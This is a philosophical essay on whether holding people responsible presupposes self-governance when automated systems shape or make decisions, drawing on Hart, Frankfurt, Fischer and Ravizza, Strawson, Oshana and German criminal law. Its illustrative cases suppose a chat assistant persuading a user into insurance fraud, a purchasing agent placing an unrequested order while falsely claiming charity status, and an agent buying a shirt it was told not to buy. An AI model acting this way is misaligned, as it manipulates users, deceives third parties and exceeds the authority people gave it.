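# Whether holding people responsible assumes that they govern themselves, when automated systems shape or make decisions

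## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Responsibility ascription means holding a particular person or body responsible for something, morally or legally. Friends and employers do this informally, while courts do it with the power of the state. A criminal court that convicts someone of fraud normally treats that person as culpable, meaning personally to blame for a wrong. Blame matters less in civil courts, which deal mostly with compensation. Liability means only that the law requires someone to pay, repair the harm or undergo punishment, and a company can be liable for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

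Lawyers and philosophers often say that these practices assume people who direct their conduct by their own judgement of reasons, which is usually called personal autonomy or self-governance. Someone who signs a contract after reading it and weighing the price governs themselves in signing, unlike someone who signs while sleepwalking. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces the idea back at least to Aristotle and places it at the core of the work of the twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. On this view, people answer for their actions because they have the capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct their own behaviour.

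Automated decision-making raises doubts about that assumption. The term covers any use of a technical system to recommend, make or carry out decisions that people would otherwise make. It includes both a credit score that a bank clerk consults before refusing a loan and software that refuses the loan itself. When a system shapes or makes a decision, it is unclear whether anyone governed themselves in the relevant way and, if nobody did, whether anyone can be responsible for the result. The answers depend largely on what "responsible" means and what it means for a practice to "presuppose" something. Both words have several senses, and people arguing about automation tend to switch between them.

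### Hart's sea captain

Hart used a story about a ship's captain to distinguish the senses of "responsible" in a 1967 essay, reprinted in 1968 in *Punishment and Responsibility*. The captain is in charge of the safety of the passengers and crew. On his last voyage he gets drunk every night, and the ship sinks, killing everyone aboard except him. People say he is insane, but the doctors disagree. He blames the winter storms. A criminal court convicts him for negligent conduct, a civil court holds him liable for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart uses "responsible" or a related word in nearly every line of the original passage. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, marks the sense of each occurrence.

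Hart found four main senses of responsibility. Role-responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as the captain's duty to keep the passengers safe. Hart also counted informal roles, as when two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Causal responsibility is bringing something about. The captain's excuse makes sense if "responsible" is meant this way, since storms can sink ships. Johnson, in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign. Her failure to stop causes an accident, though she may not be to blame for it.

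The two courts establish liability-responsibility, which means that the captain has to face punishment, pay compensation or, in its moral form, accept blame. Hart pointed out that English uses tense to distinguish this from causation. When we say that a living person *was* responsible for a loss, we mean that she caused it, and when we say that she *is* responsible, we mean that she must answer for it. The last sense, capacity-responsibility, consists of the psychological abilities to understand, to reason and to control what one does. The doctors vouch for these abilities in the captain when they reject the rumour of insanity.

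Self-governance belongs with capacity, but a person can have an ability without using it on a given occasion. Gardner (2008) illustrates this in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* with a case in which A hits B, and B knocks C over. If the blow sent B flying into C, there is no point in asking B for his reasons, because he was only a heavy object in the event. If the blow enraged B and he attacked C, believing C was A, he can explain himself, however badly. B is a competent adult in both versions, but he uses that competence in knocking C over only in the second. Gardner adds that even the falling B may have something to answer for if a shouted warning would have saved C, which matters later for people who supervise machines.

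Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply Hart's scheme to automated systems. They accept that an AI system can cause harm. They hold that it can also have a role, but only in the thin sense of having tasks, not moral or legal duties. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes the company's new personal assistants as able to "take on ongoing responsibilities", which on this scheme can only mean tasks. Porter and colleagues leave capacity-responsibility out of their framework because they assume that the humans involved have it. That is sensible for most purposes, since designers and operators are usually competent, but it means the framework does not address whether a competent person whose choice a system has shaped or replaced still exercised that competence.

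### Free will, control and machine autonomy

Self-governance is easily confused with three other ideas, the oldest of which is free will. Determinism is the thesis that past events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone could be responsible if it were true. Some legal scholars think punishment should reflect doubts about this. Stephen Morse disagrees in *Responsibility and Mental Capacity* (2013). He assumes that determinism or something close to it is true, and argues that criminal law is compatible with it because the distinctions courts draw still hold. For example, a forger acts for reasons and a sleepwalker does not, even if everything they both do has causes.

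Questions about automation mostly don't require settling the dispute over determinism. If determinism is true, it was true before computers existed and applies to every official equally, so it cannot explain why an official who works from a computer's recommendation should be less responsible than one who works from a paper file.

Control over an outcome is also distinct from self-governance. A saver who picks a pension fund after careful thought governs her own conduct but has no control over what the market does next. A person can also control an outcome without governing himself. Gardner describes a man who has checked his front door twenty times and goes back to check again. He has full control over the lock, but no evidence that the door is locked can stop him, so his checking does not respond to reasons. When a system makes a decision in someone's place, that person first loses control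 over the outcome. Whether the person also loses self-governance needs a separate argument.

Machine autonomy, finally, is a system's capacity to produce outputs that nobody fixed in advance. Engineers have good reason to use the term this way. Porter and colleagues note that systems built by machine learning are often under-specified, meaning that they reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes their outputs harder to predict. But even a roulette wheel has autonomy in this sense. Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems are moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers give other reasons, some of which may become less convincing over time, but calling a system autonomous in the engineers' sense doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent.

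### What "presupposes" can mean

The claim that criminal responsibility presupposes self-governance could be about what has to be true in each case. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observed that in advanced legal systems liability to punishment, at least for serious crimes, depends on certain mental conditions. He thought these were easiest to state negatively, as excuses. For example, the accused must not have been unconscious or mistaken about the physical consequences of his movements. If self-governance is a condition of this kind, a conviction cannot stand without it.

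The assumption that people govern themselves could also be one that holds until somebody rebuts it. New York's penal law, which Open Casebook's *Insanity* reprints, makes lack of criminal responsibility through mental disease or defect an affirmative defence. The defendant has to prove that the disease or defect left them without "substantial capacity to know or appreciate" either the nature and consequences of their conduct or that it was wrong. If nobody raises the point, the court does not inquire. Ordinary life works much the same way. Gardner remarks that when another person knocks us over we ask why they did it, and that this is a fair question to start with even if it turns out that somebody pushed them.

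The third possibility is a claim about what justifies the practice as a whole. Punishment is a burden that the state imposes by force, and according to one familiar argument, this is fair only if the person had the ability and a reasonable chance to avoid it. Such a justification can support a rule without being part of it. Voting-age laws, for example, rest on some view about when people can judge for themselves, but polling clerks do not test voters' judgement. Johnson describes a rival account that does not require human freedom, on which we hold people responsible in order to pressure them to behave better.

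These readings differ in what an automated system could undermine. Suppose an official signed what a computer put in front of her. If self-governance is a condition in each case, whoever accuses her must be ready to show that she exercised her own judgement. If it is a rebuttable assumption, she must show that the system displaced her judgement, and having been busy will probably not be enough. If it is the moral ground of the practice, her case alone proves little. A challenge to the practice would need evidence that work of this kind no longer leaves people a fair chance to avoid doing wrong.

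### The argument, and three cases

The worry about automation can now take the form of an argument:

1. Responsibility for an outcome requires that the person governed themselves in bringing it about.
2. Automated systems remove or weaken that self-governance.
3. So the person is not responsible for the outcome.

In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze writes that philosophers usually hold people morally responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. If a bank turns loan decisions over entirely to a program whose outputs nobody can predict, both conditions seem to fail.

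The meaning of each premise, however, depends on the sense of its terms. If "responsibility" in premise 1 means causal responsibility, the premise is false, as the storms show. It looks false for role-responsibility too, since the captain's duties do not lapse while he is drunk. For liability, whether it is true depends on the branch of law. Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies*, a draft for the Council of Europe, argues that the supposed problem of control comes from one moral theory, which focuses on the agent's conduct and gives too little weight to the victim's interest in security. Yeung lists other models that a legal system could adopt, including strict responsibility, which needs no proof of fault, and compulsory insurance. Premise 1 is most plausible for moral blame and serious crime.

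The captain is a difficult case even there. By the time the ship was in trouble, he was presumably in no state to weigh reasons, yet nobody in the story thinks this excuses him. The natural reply is that he governed himself earlier, when he started drinking. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for grounding responsibility for a present event in an earlier choice that the person controlled. Anyone who allows tracing must read "in bringing it about" in premise 1 broadly enough to include the earlier choice, and premise 2 must then cover that choice too.

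Premise 2 is also ambiguous, because "remove" and "weaken" are very different claims, and because evidence that people have lost control over outcomes can be mistaken for evidence that they have stopped governing themselves. If premise 1 is about self-governance and premise 2 is about control, the conclusion does not follow. Three cases illustrate the differences between these possibilities.

In case 1 a chat assistant talks a user into a fraud. The user is short of money and, over several evenings of conversation, is persuaded to send an insurer a claim for a theft that never happened. Nobody else touched the form, so the user had complete control over the act, but it is unclear how far the judgement behind it was the user's own. Taking advice from such systems is now common. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them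 to decide what to buy.

In case 2, a benefits officer approves a system's mistaken recommendation to stop a payment, and an entitled claimant goes without the money. The officer had the authority to refuse and the mental capacity that Hart's doctors looked for. She may not have used that capacity, and instead accepted the system's output without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Or she may have looked and found nothing on the screen to check the recommendation against.

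In case 3, a firm has left a purchasing agent running, which is a program with access to the firm's accounts. The agent places a fraudulent order that nobody asked for, and gets a charity discount by falsely telling the supplier that the firm is a charity. No human makes any choice at the time.

Agents that can spend money are in ordinary use. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that these assistants can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Purchases through OpenAI's own payment feature need the user's approval, which puts them nearer to case 2. But *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes a service in which companies set a budget and rules and leave the buying to the agent.

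It can still be unclear whether anyone asked for what an automated system did. Aashis Luitel, in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the purchase goes through because the user approved a standing authorisation weeks before and the retailer's system receives only a valid permission to pay. The user governed themselves when they gave that permission, and again when they said not to buy. Neither act was a decision to order the shirt, so whether premise 1 is met depends on how much the earlier permission covers.

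## Accounts of agency, and whether responsibility requires autonomy

A person can govern one act without governing much of her life, so premise 1 leaves open how much self-governance a person needs to be responsible. Suppose that Ruth, who is forty, belongs to a small religious community. The elders chose her friends, her room and her job at a bakery in the town. They also keep her bank card, and she accepts all of this as right. One afternoon, when nobody is looking, she takes fifty pounds from the till. Nobody told her to do it, and she knows that the money belongs to the baker and that taking it is wrong.

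Most people would hold Ruth morally responsible for the theft, meaning that blame would in principle be a fitting response to her. The elders' control over her life might make people gentler with her, but it would hardly shift responsibility for the theft to someone else. Philosophers who accept that verdict give different grounds for it, and they disagree about Ruth's responsibility when the story changes slightly.

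### Whether she could have done otherwise

One obvious ground is that Ruth could have left the money where it was. According to the principle of alternative possibilities, people are responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. Ordinary excuses seem to support this principle. *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. Blaming Kurt no longer seems right once we learn that a bully forced him to do it or that somebody had brainwashed him.

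Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. In his first examples, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from terror, he is not responsible for the act. But Jones might instead notice the threat, be someone who would have given in to it, and still act only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thought that the threat then does not reduce his responsibility.

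A critic can answer that Jones was still free to defy the threat and suffer for it. To rule this out, Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to act in a certain way but would rather not reveal it. Black watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against Black's wishes, Black would step in with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference in Jones's brain, whichever the critic agrees would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt remarked that the example would work equally well with a machine programmed to do Black's job.

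He argued that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only when it explains what they did. He therefore proposed a replacement principle, on which someone is not responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. This excuses Jones when he acts from terror, but not when he acts for his own reasons while Black looks on.

An influential objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. He needs an early sign, and Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might twitch whenever he is about to decide a certain way. If the twitch guarantees the decision, then something earlier had already settled it, and anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the twitch does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided the other way. So the example never shows someone who is responsible but has no alternative.

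In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Martin Fischer grants for the sake of argument that Jones is not responsible if an earlier cause settled his decision. He argues that Black's presence still cannot excuse Jones, because Black removed the alternatives without affecting anything that led to the decision. Opponents can say that the earlier cause removed them too, so the reply is unlikely to end the argument about determinism. It does support the narrower point that a means of forcing a decision does not lessen anyone's responsibility if it is never used. If the elders had secretly been ready to make Ruth take the money but never needed to, she would be no less responsible for taking it.

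### Four conditions for responsible agency

If alternatives are not what matters, the explanation has to lie in how Ruth actually came to take the money. Frankfurt proposed such an explanation in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. On his account, a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), describes this as a "mesh" between two levels of desire and stresses that the higher one need not be based on reflection or values. An addict who hates his craving lacks this mesh when he takes the drug.

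A person can act freely in this sense without having free will. Frankfurt thought that people can be responsible even if their will is not free. His example was an addict who is glad to be addicted. The man's craving would make him take the drug whatever he preferred, but he also wants it to, and Frankfurt held him responsible for taking the drug.

On this account, Ruth acted freely if she was content to let her wish for the money move her, no matter who chose her job. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, raised two difficulties. First, a higher-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority unless the person also identifies with it, in which case its authority comes from that identification rather than from its being higher-order. Second, the account ignores where higher-order desires come from. The citizens of *Brave New World* might well want to be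 moved by the desires their rulers gave them, a point developed in arguments from manipulation.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), focused instead on the process that produces an act, which they called its mechanism. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism and an overwhelming urge is another. A person has guidance control over an act when it comes from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons and is her own. This account allows Jones to be responsible even though Black ensured that he could not have done otherwise, because the deliberation Jones actually used would have led him to act differently if his reasons had been different and Black had not intervened.

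Moderate responsiveness requires more of a person in recognising reasons than in acting on them. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could understand, and some of them must be moral reasons. A driver who saw a £100 fine as a reason not to park on the pavement, but saw no such reason in a £200 fine, would fail this requirement. To meet the requirement for acting on reasons, there need only be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza defended this weaker requirement by arguing that a mechanism that can react to one incentive can react to any. The philosopher Alfred Mele replied with the case of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it caught fire, but not for his daughter's wedding next door. It seems harsh to blame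 him for missing the wedding, which suggests that the requirement is too weak.

The mechanism is a person's own when she has taken responsibility for it. She must see herself as the source of what she does, accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for it, and base this view of herself on suitable evidence. Most children come to see themselves this way as their parents thank and scold them. If Ruth's upbringing was ordinary in this respect, she has guidance control, because she would have shut the till if the baker had walked in and she does not doubt that she opened it.

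R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) requires "powers of reflective self-control", the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in their light. It has no ownership requirement. McDonald notes in *Kantian Responsibility and the Self* (2020) that this moves the emphasis away from free will. The powers are general abilities, so Ruth had both even though she used neither.

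Wallace reached this condition by asking when it is fair to hold someone responsible, and he thought that being responsible just means that it is fair to hold you responsible. Fischer, in a chapter in O'Connor and Sandis, disputes this second claim because a person can be a suitable target for blame even when blaming her would be unfair. Ruth may be an example. The elders left her without money of her own, so perhaps they are in no position to blame her, but it doesn't follow that she did nothing blameworthy.

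P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), thought that the practice of holding people responsible needs no theory of free will. It rests on reactive attitudes, such as gratitude for goodwill and resentment of contempt or indifference. We drop resentment when we learn that the person meant no harm, perhaps because she lost her balance or didn't realise we were there. We also drop it when we see people as "incapacitated in some or all respects for ordinary personal relationships" (quoted by Watson). The Open University's course material on Strawson gives children and addicts as examples. Towards them we take a more objective attitude and think about treatment and consequences. Strawson saw no reason for determinism to dislodge resentment in general, because its truth would not show that everybody is incapacitated in this way. Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of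 Morals* (2020) points out that Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction, which does not fit some readers' view that he means only that we are psychologically unable to give up the reactive attitudes.

On Strawson's view, the baker may resent Ruth unless life among the elders has left her unable to deal with other people as one adult with another. This standard is vague, and resentment cannot settle whether someone meets it. Watson, for example, admits that he loathed an American Nazi in a television documentary without seeing him as at all open to moral argument. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2025) objects to Strawson's assumption that neurotypical adults are the only responsible agents, or the model for all the others. This objection is a good reason to look at what a particular person can do before exempting her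 because she belongs to some group.

All four conditions can count Ruth as responsible in the original story. Changes to her state of mind pull them apart.

| | Ruth hates her wish for the money but takes it | Ruth grew up believing that the elders act through her | Ruth understands rules and penalties but no moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (1971) | Did not act freely; her responsibility is disputed | Responsible if she wants the wish to move her | Responsible if she wants the wish to move her |
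| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible if some sufficient reason would have stopped her | Not responsible if she never came to see herself as the source of her acts | Not responsible |
| Wallace | Responsible if she has both powers | Responsible if she has both powers | Not responsible |
| Strawson | Responsible unless the wish was a compulsion | Depends on whether the belief unfits her for ordinary relationships | Probably exempt |

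The reluctant thief is a problem for Frankfurt's account. If the mesh marks the boundary of responsibility, her dislike of her own motive excuses her even though she acted on it. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, doubts that Frankfurt meant this. Her example is a teacher who wants to be moved by her desire to prepare a class but reads a novel instead, and she says Frankfurt did not intend to exempt such people from blame. Fischer is less sure that someone who acts against a second-order volition can be acting freely in the sense responsibility requires. Arpaly's reading leads to the more believable judgment of Ruth, but it means that the mesh is not necessary for responsibility.

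### Running a life and performing an act

None of the four conditions concerns who keeps Ruth's bank card. Yet she plainly lacks autonomy in one familiar sense, and many philosophers treat autonomy as a requirement for responsibility. In *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, Oshana (2002) attributes this view to a confusion between being autonomous, a global state that concerns how a person's life goes as a whole, and acting autonomously, which is local and concerns one act or decision. Local autonomy seems closely tied to responsibility for the act, and Oshana thinks people wrongly infer from this that responsibility requires global autonomy too.

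Radoilska (2022), in *Autonomy and Responsibility*, quotes Oshana on a submissive person much like Ruth. Oshana holds that he is not autonomous but remains "a competent subject of moral address", as long as neither his own psychology nor the people he follows have incapacitated him socially or in what he can know. We can tell him that he did wrong and expect him to understand. If the elders had kept Ruth so ignorant that she could not see what was wrong with emptying a stranger's till, Oshana's reason for holding her responsible would no longer apply.

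Oshana also argues that autonomy and responsibility require different kinds of rationality. Autonomy requires only a "thin" kind, the ability to form consistent plans and find means to carry them out. Responsibility requires a "thick" kind that includes understanding moral reasons, which apply whatever the person wants. So while Ruth is responsible without being autonomous, a man who ran his own affairs very efficiently but couldn't understand moral reasons might be autonomous without being responsible.

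The argument shows that people can be responsible without being in charge of their own lives. But it does not refute premise 1, because that premise is about whether the person governed themselves in bringing about the outcome, and Oshana accepts that responsibility is closely tied to this local kind of autonomy.

### Autonomy as the more demanding condition

Arpaly and Fischer also challenge the local tie. Arpaly observes that many theories of autonomy cover far fewer acts than we are responsible for. Laura Ekstrom, for instance, suggests that people act autonomously only on motives that they have critically evaluated, that nobody coerced them into having, and that fit with the rest of their outlook. Arpaly points out that the divided hero of *Crime and Punishment* would probably fail that test, though he is surely responsible for the murder he commits.

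J. David Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The conversation turns into a shouting match, and the man later realises that stored-up grievances had already led him to decide to end the friendship. He feels that his resentment was speaking rather than he himself. Velleman does not count the outburst as the man's full-fledged action, but does not want to deny that the man is responsible for it. He proposes that the man had a duty to keep watch on himself and is to blame for failing to do so. This is a form of tracing, as in the case of the drunken captain.

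Arpaly accepts that tracing sometimes works. If a woman knows that missing a dose of lithium makes her irritable, and she shouts at a friend after neglecting to take it, her fault may well be the neglect. But Arpaly doubts that tracing always works. We often blame people for an outburst even if they had never felt such rage before, or had tried everything they could think of to control it. Few people shape their characters deliberately enough for us to trace every later weakness to an earlier choice. Tracing also has trouble explaining praise. If the friend had been behaving worse and worse, the woman might deserve some credit for the sudden break, but no one can earn credit for a failure of vigilance.

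Radoilska connects this with Arpaly's discussion of Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, and finds that he can't. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to moral reasons without realising it. Yet he does not control himself in the ordinary sense, since he acts against his own judgement. If Arpaly is right and responsibility requires self-governance, then self-governance must be something looser than following one's own considered judgement.

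Fischer reaches a similar view by considering weakness of will. People often do what they think they shouldn't, and we hold them responsible for it. In O'Connor and Sandis, he argues that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient, because autonomy also requires something like "being guided internally". This could naturally mean acting in accordance with what one thinks is right or reasonable, which weak-willed people fail to do.

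Ruth's theft is a hard case for this idea. She sincerely believes that she should defer to the elders, and the theft may be the only thing she has done in years without their guidance. Fischer discusses a deferential housewife who stands up for her own interests while believing that she ought not to, and he doubts that we should confidently call this autonomous. By the same reasoning, Ruth did not clearly act autonomously even on that afternoon. Oshana could say that Ruth did, because Oshana's notion of acting autonomously is less demanding. Both would still agree that Ruth is responsible.

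Part of this disagreement is over what "autonomous" means. Arpaly cites Fischer and Ravizza as philosophers who more or less equate autonomous acts with acts we are responsible for, whereas Fischer's own chapter distinguishes the two. If "autonomous" means only "under guidance control", then responsibility does require autonomy, but the claim is not very informative. If it means acting on values one has examined and accepted, people are often responsible for acts that are not autonomous.

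### Arguments for a closer connection

Kantians have the strongest reasons for tying responsibility to autonomy. For Kant, autonomy is the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. It does not depend on who manages a person's money, so Ruth has it as fully as the elders do. Holding her responsible means treating her as someone who could have acted on that law. McDonald describes Christine Korsgaard's more recent version, in which people constitute themselves as agents by following two principles. The hypothetical imperative requires them to take the necessary means to their ends, and the categorical imperative requires them to act only on principles that they could will everyone to adopt.

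McDonald objects that Korsgaard leaves too little room for responsibility for wrongdoing. Ruth broke the categorical imperative when she took the money. If following it is what makes someone an agent, it is hard to say who is to blame for the theft. A Kantian can reply that agency requires only the capacity to follow these principles, which people can exercise badly. The reply seems right, but it brings Kantian autonomy close to Wallace's powers of reflective self-control, which Ruth also has.

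Meyers, in *Poverty, Responsibility Practices, and Social Welfare*, defends the link between responsibility and autonomy without relying on Kant. She treats autonomy as a set of everyday skills, such as introspection, memory, imagination, reasoning and sticking to decisions. In her view, nearly all adults have enough of these skills to be significantly autonomous in some parts of their lives. Oppressive societies rely on these skills too, because subordinated people need them to do their work and stay out of trouble, and people tend to start using them in other areas where the powerful don't want them to. Meyers thinks criminal law rightly exempts children and people with severe mental disorders because their skills are undeveloped or badly impaired. On her account, Ruth, who serves customers all day and avoids trouble with the elders, is responsible partly because she is autonomous, whereas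 Oshana would call her responsible but not autonomous.

Radoilska argues that when autonomy means self-governance and responsibility means accountability, both rest on the same core of active agency. They differ in time span, since we usually ask about self-governance over a life and about accountability for particular acts. This view concedes much of Oshana's position, because someone can exercise that core agency in a single act while other people run most of her life.

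Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues that autonomy entails a robust form of responsibility. We credit or criticize people for how they use their autonomy, which makes little sense unless they are responsible for what they do with it. We also think it worse to interfere with a man who knowingly walks onto an unsafe bridge than with one who doesn't know it is unsafe, and Knutzen explains this partly by the first man's greater responsibility for his choice. A lack of options reduces both autonomy and responsibility, as when someone trapped in a pit can decide only when to nap. Philosophers also often say that autonomous people author their own lives, and authors are responsible for what they write.

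The responsibility in question must be accountability, which makes it fair for a person to bear the consequences of her act, and not just what philosophers call attributability, which means that the act reflects what she is like. Knutzen argues that accountability requires a capacity to appreciate and respond to the reasons that bear on a choice, and compares a person without it to someone throwing darts blindfolded. Suppose a precocious seven-year-old wants to do something dangerous. If she has a settled outlook of her own, that gives us some reason not to stop her, but a real grasp of what is at stake would give us a much better one. Theories that define autonomy purely by the structure of a person's desires, such as Frankfurt's, leave out this capacity.

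Michael McKenna offers a counterexample to the entailment. Tal gives a sick friend medicine from a mislabelled bottle and poisons her. McKenna holds that Tal acted autonomously, because he followed his own principle of attempting to help those who suffer, but is not morally responsible for the poisoning. Knutzen replies that this relies on the word "attempting", since most people's principle is to help their friends, which Tal did not do. The reply is persuasive about Tal, and it suggests that being badly misinformed can reduce a person's autonomy even if nobody set out to deceive them.

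But Knutzen says explicitly that all autonomous agents are responsible agents, while some responsible agents are not autonomous. Premise 1 needs all responsible agents to be autonomous, so Knutzen sides with Fischer against it. He adds that, other things being equal, more autonomy over a choice brings more responsibility for it. Ruth has little responsibility for having no savings at forty, since the elders left her no say. She has a good deal more responsibility for the theft, because she could have left the till shut.

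### The least that responsibility requires

Most of these philosophers can agree on the modest condition that, when the person acted, she was able to recognise reasons for and against the act, including moral ones, and to act on them. This reasons-responsiveness is central to guidance control, Wallace's two powers and Oshana's thick rationality, and is roughly what Kantian autonomy amounts to if having the capacity is enough. Arpaly uses it to explain why nobody should blame a dog for chewing a child's favourite toy. The dog does not understand "favourite" or "mine", so it cannot respond to the reason for leaving the toy alone.

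The condition does not require that the person used the ability well or approved of her motive. It may not require a decision either. Radoilska discusses Angela Smith's example of forgetting a friend's birthday, which nobody does for a reason. Smith thinks we can still answer for it if it reflects how little we care about the friend's feelings. Douglas Portmore adds that such attitudes remain open to reasons, since the friend's resentment may lead us to change them.

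Frankfurt's 1971 account does without this condition, because a second-order volition needs no moral understanding, while libertarians about free will think that responsibility requires much more. The dissertation *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy* proposes a weaker condition, that responsible agents need only be susceptible to how other people react to them, though it treats this susceptibility as a step towards responding fully to moral considerations.

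If premise 1 requires only this ability, premise 2 becomes harder to establish, because the software would have to damage people's capacity to recognise reasons, or to act on them, when they act. Software that plans a warehouse worker's day to the minute may leave him as able as Ruth was to see why he shouldn't steal the stock. Someone who takes orders from nobody can also lose that capacity, for example if another person drugs his coffee.

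## Criminal guilt and the assumption of self-determination

German courts have been unusually open about assuming that offenders govern themselves. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, ruled on whether the country could ratify the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union new powers over criminal law. The judges wrote in paragraph 364 that criminal law rests on the principle of culpability, and that nobody can be guilty without "personal autonomy", self-determination and the free will to choose between right and wrong. They derived the principle from human dignity and counted it among the parts of the constitution that nobody may amend, so neither the EU nor the German parliament can abolish it.

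The official English translation makes the link with autonomy look closer than it is. It uses "personal autonomy" where the German original, quoted in Hörnle's *Kriminalstrafe ohne Schuldvorwurf* (2013), has *Eigenverantwortung*, which is nearer to "responsibility for oneself". Based on that word alone, the claim would be nearly circular, because responsibility would presuppose responsibility. The rest of the sentence is more informative, since it describes someone who determines his own actions and can choose between lawful and unlawful conduct.

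Hörnle notes that the judges closely followed a 1952 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court. In that case, a lawyer had threatened to drop a client's defence unless she paid him, and the court had to decide whether he was guilty if he did not realise that this was unlawful. The ruling included a general account of guilt, which Hirsch (2010) quotes at length in *Zur gegenwärtigen deutschen Diskussion über Willensfreiheit und Strafrecht*. According to the court, finding someone guilty means reproaching him for choosing to do wrong when he could have chosen to obey the law. The court thought this reproach was justified because human beings are made for free, responsible and moral self-determination.

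Neither court was dealing with a defendant who claimed to lack self-determination, so neither ruling shows how anyone would establish it at a trial.

### How a German court establishes guilt

Suppose a German court tries Ruth, the bakery worker whose elders run her life, for taking the fifty pounds. The judges first ask whether her act fits the legal definition of an offence. She took someone else's money and meant to keep it, which is theft. They then ask whether the act was unlawful. An act that fits the definition normally is, so they look further only if something points to a justification such as self-defence.

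The judges consider guilt last, and here too they need no positive proof that Ruth was capable of it. According to Willaschek, in *Der Begriff der Willensfreiheit im deutschen Strafrecht*, they only have to establish that none of the grounds for excluding guilt in the criminal code applies. Children under fourteen are never capable of guilt, and courts assess those between fourteen and seventeen individually. Section 20 of the code excludes the guilt of adults if a serious mental disorder, a profound disturbance of consciousness or an intellectual disability made them unable, when they acted, to see that the act was wrong or to act on that insight. Separate rules protect people who could not have known that they were breaking the law or who acted to escape grave danger.

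None of this helps Ruth, and the court will convict her without asking who keeps her bank card. Trial courts do not test for autonomy over a whole life, although the Bundesverfassungsgericht seems to describe it when it also speaks of the human aspiration "to be free to determine their own being". Section 20 concerns one act and two abilities that together are very close to reasons-responsiveness.

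Most German criminal lawyers nevertheless think that guilt requires something more. Willaschek sums up their doctrine in four theses:

1. Guilt presupposes free will, in the sense of being able to act otherwise.
2. Nobody can prove or disprove empirically that people have free will in this sense.
3. Criminal law therefore rests on the postulate that people normally have it.
4. In each case, the court may assume that the defendant had it unless special circumstances suggest otherwise.

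The fourth thesis does not follow from the third, since people could normally have free will even if a particular defendant did not. Supporters of the doctrine reject an old description of free will as a fiction that the state needs, because calling it a fiction implies that it does not exist, and they claim only that nobody can know whether it does.

Some neuroscientists think they do know. Hirsch describes the experiment they rely on most, which Benjamin Libet carried out in 1979. People spontaneously decided to move a finger or the whole right hand, and noted on a kind of clock when they decided. The brain activity that prepares a movement always began before the time they noted. Hirsch agrees with critics that this shows little about complex actions, because the subjects had practised these tiny movements and agreed beforehand to make them.

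### Objections to an unprovable assumption

One of Willaschek's objections to the doctrine is that it makes no difference in court. Judges check for youth and mental disorder, and if they find neither, they treat the defendant as capable of guilt, whatever they believe about free will or its relevance to guilt.

Willaschek also thinks that the doctrine makes punishment unfair. If a colleague tells you a cold-blooded lie, gains a great deal from it and later sincerely regrets it, you should not hold it against him once you learn that a stroke had temporarily destroyed his ability to consider other people's points of view. If doctors can only say there is about a 50% chance that the stroke had this effect, Willaschek argues that you still should not blame the colleague, because you would be doing so on suspicion. A state that admits it cannot know whether offenders have free will is in the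 same position when it punishes them for misusing their free will.

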